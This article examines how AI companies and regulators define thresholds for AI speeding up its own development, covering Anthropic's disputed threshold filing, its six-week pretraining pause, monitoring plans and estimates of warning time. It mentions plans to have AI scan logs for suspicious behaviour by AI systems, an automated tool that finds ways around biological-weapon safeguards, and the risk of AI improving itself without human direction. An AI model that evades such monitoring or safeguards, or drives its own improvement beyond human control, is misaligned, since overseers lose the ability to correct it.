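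Other companies set different thresholds. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if its help is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.

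A doubled pace would count as "dramatic acceleration" at Anthropic but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold. A 2023 survey of AI researchers that Hastings-Woodhouse cites used a still higher threshold, defining an intelligence explosion as progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years. OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last several months before its threshold counts as met. In three months at five times the old pace, AI would make 15 months' worth of progress. Google's wording is more open to interpretation, since people can disagree about how much acceleration is substantial.

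The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a quantity that is much easier to measure, the number of calculations used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if that number is more than 10^25. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about a month to do that many calculations, while the Colossus 2 data centre could do them in about six hours.

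Training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's ability, and it doesn't measure acceleration. If software becomes three times more efficient each year, a model that took 10^25 calculations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, far below the limit. The count also leaves out the compute that a finished model uses to reason or do research. The European Commission can adjust the limit and add models that fall below it, but someone must first notice that those models are dangerous.

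### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's threshold became news because the company had to describe its risks to investors before selling shares. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the filing. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that it had already recognised one too late. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in the same amendment Anthropic first said it "may imminently meet" its threshold, though no current model had crossed it.

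METR published its assessment three days later. On 6 November Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, and called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

On 9 November, Anthropic said in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic said in the third version of the filing that the company had met it, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the second concerns where the company's research is heading, not just this model.

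The published data can't settle whether Cotra was right about the pace already observed, because METR's range for the speed-up includes values above and below two. The answer depends just as much on the choice of baseline. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up of 2025 had come mainly from factors other than AI. If new training methods alone had raised the pace to 1.4 times its older level, for example, AI would have to double the pace again, to 2.8 times the older level, to cross the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view.

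Using expected rather than past progress avoids a long delay in detecting acceleration. Suppose the pace of progress doubles on 1 January. A comparison based on the past twelve months would show a factor of only 1.5 at the end of June and would not show a factor of two until the end of December. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see the evidence for it. Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models, and the filing does not say which models these are, how much acceleration the company expects or when.

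The company's coming share sale gives it legal reasons to disclose a risk early, but a claim that its AI will soon speed up its own development can also attract buyers. Salvaggio discusses the talk of self-improvement in light of the sale and the redacted evidence. Both are good reasons to ask for the data, though METR's outside estimate was higher than the company's own public one.

### What Anthropic did next

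Anthropic's earlier policy required it to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because competitors might not stop. The current policy promises a delay in some cases, such as when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the same threshold. Anthropic will rarely have such evidence if the leading American companies are only a few months apart.

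Otherwise the policy mainly lists plans for this threshold. Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and deeper tests of its models' behaviour. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that Anthropic completed one related goal in October by building an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

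On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company wanted better security and alignment before training the next generation, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision. He does not mention the threshold in that passage. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work, and that OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

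The delay shows that a leading company can slow down voluntarily without investors punishing it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. But the delay slows only one part of the research loop. If training normally takes three months, six more weeks lengthen that round by half, while existing models can keep finding better methods, which would be ready when training began.

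Amodei also wants governments to block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists another of the proposals, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's leaders likewise called for proof that safeguards are sufficient before progress continues past each successive threshold. Such rules would turn policy thresholds into real limits, but regulators would face the same measurement problems that Anthropic and METR had.

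On the same day, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, also warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. His statement, "We need to draw a line in the sand", published by the Prime Minister's Office, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to seek such an agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency. The warning is not new evidence about how near the tipping point is. It also concerns human control, which people could lose even if progress did not accelerate.

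### How much warning there might be

The most useful measurement would be the strength of the research loop, which becomes self-sustaining at a value of one. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that the strength is now about 0.6, while Naam's imply that it is at most 0.2. The table shows how many months would remain if each measurement were six months old by the time anyone acted on it. The row for 0.8 covers the case in which even the higher estimate is too low.

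| Measured strength | Strength grows 25% a year | Strength doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 81 months | 22 months |
| 0.6 | 21 months | 3 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | crossed 2 months ago |

The warning could therefore come years ahead or too late, and both the strength of the loop and its growth rate are poorly known. A single estimate is not enough, but repeated measurements with the same method would at least show whether the loop is getting stronger, even if its exact strength remained uncertain.

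Crossing the threshold might also be hard to notice. Suppose software efficiency first doubles in 100 days. With returns of 1.1, the next two doublings take 94 and 88 days. With returns of 0.9, they take 108 and 117. The accelerating case completes all three doublings in about nine months, only six weeks sooner than the other. If returns stayed at 1.1, the doubling time would take more than two years to halve, which would leave time to respond. But growing automation could make the feedback loop much stronger during those years.

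Some indicators change before the pace of progress does. *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic proposed three metrics for tracking AI's growing role in its own development, and published data on automation, the oversight of AI agents and safety spending. The share of research that AI leads can rise months before the resulting models appear in test scores. But the share alone does not measure how much research has sped up, so a rise can be a false alarm.

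Anthropic's policy suggests it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger milder precautions. For instance, a company could commit to outside inspection once AI leads half of its research. It could check that share every month, whereas confirming from past results that the pace of progress has doubled might take a year.
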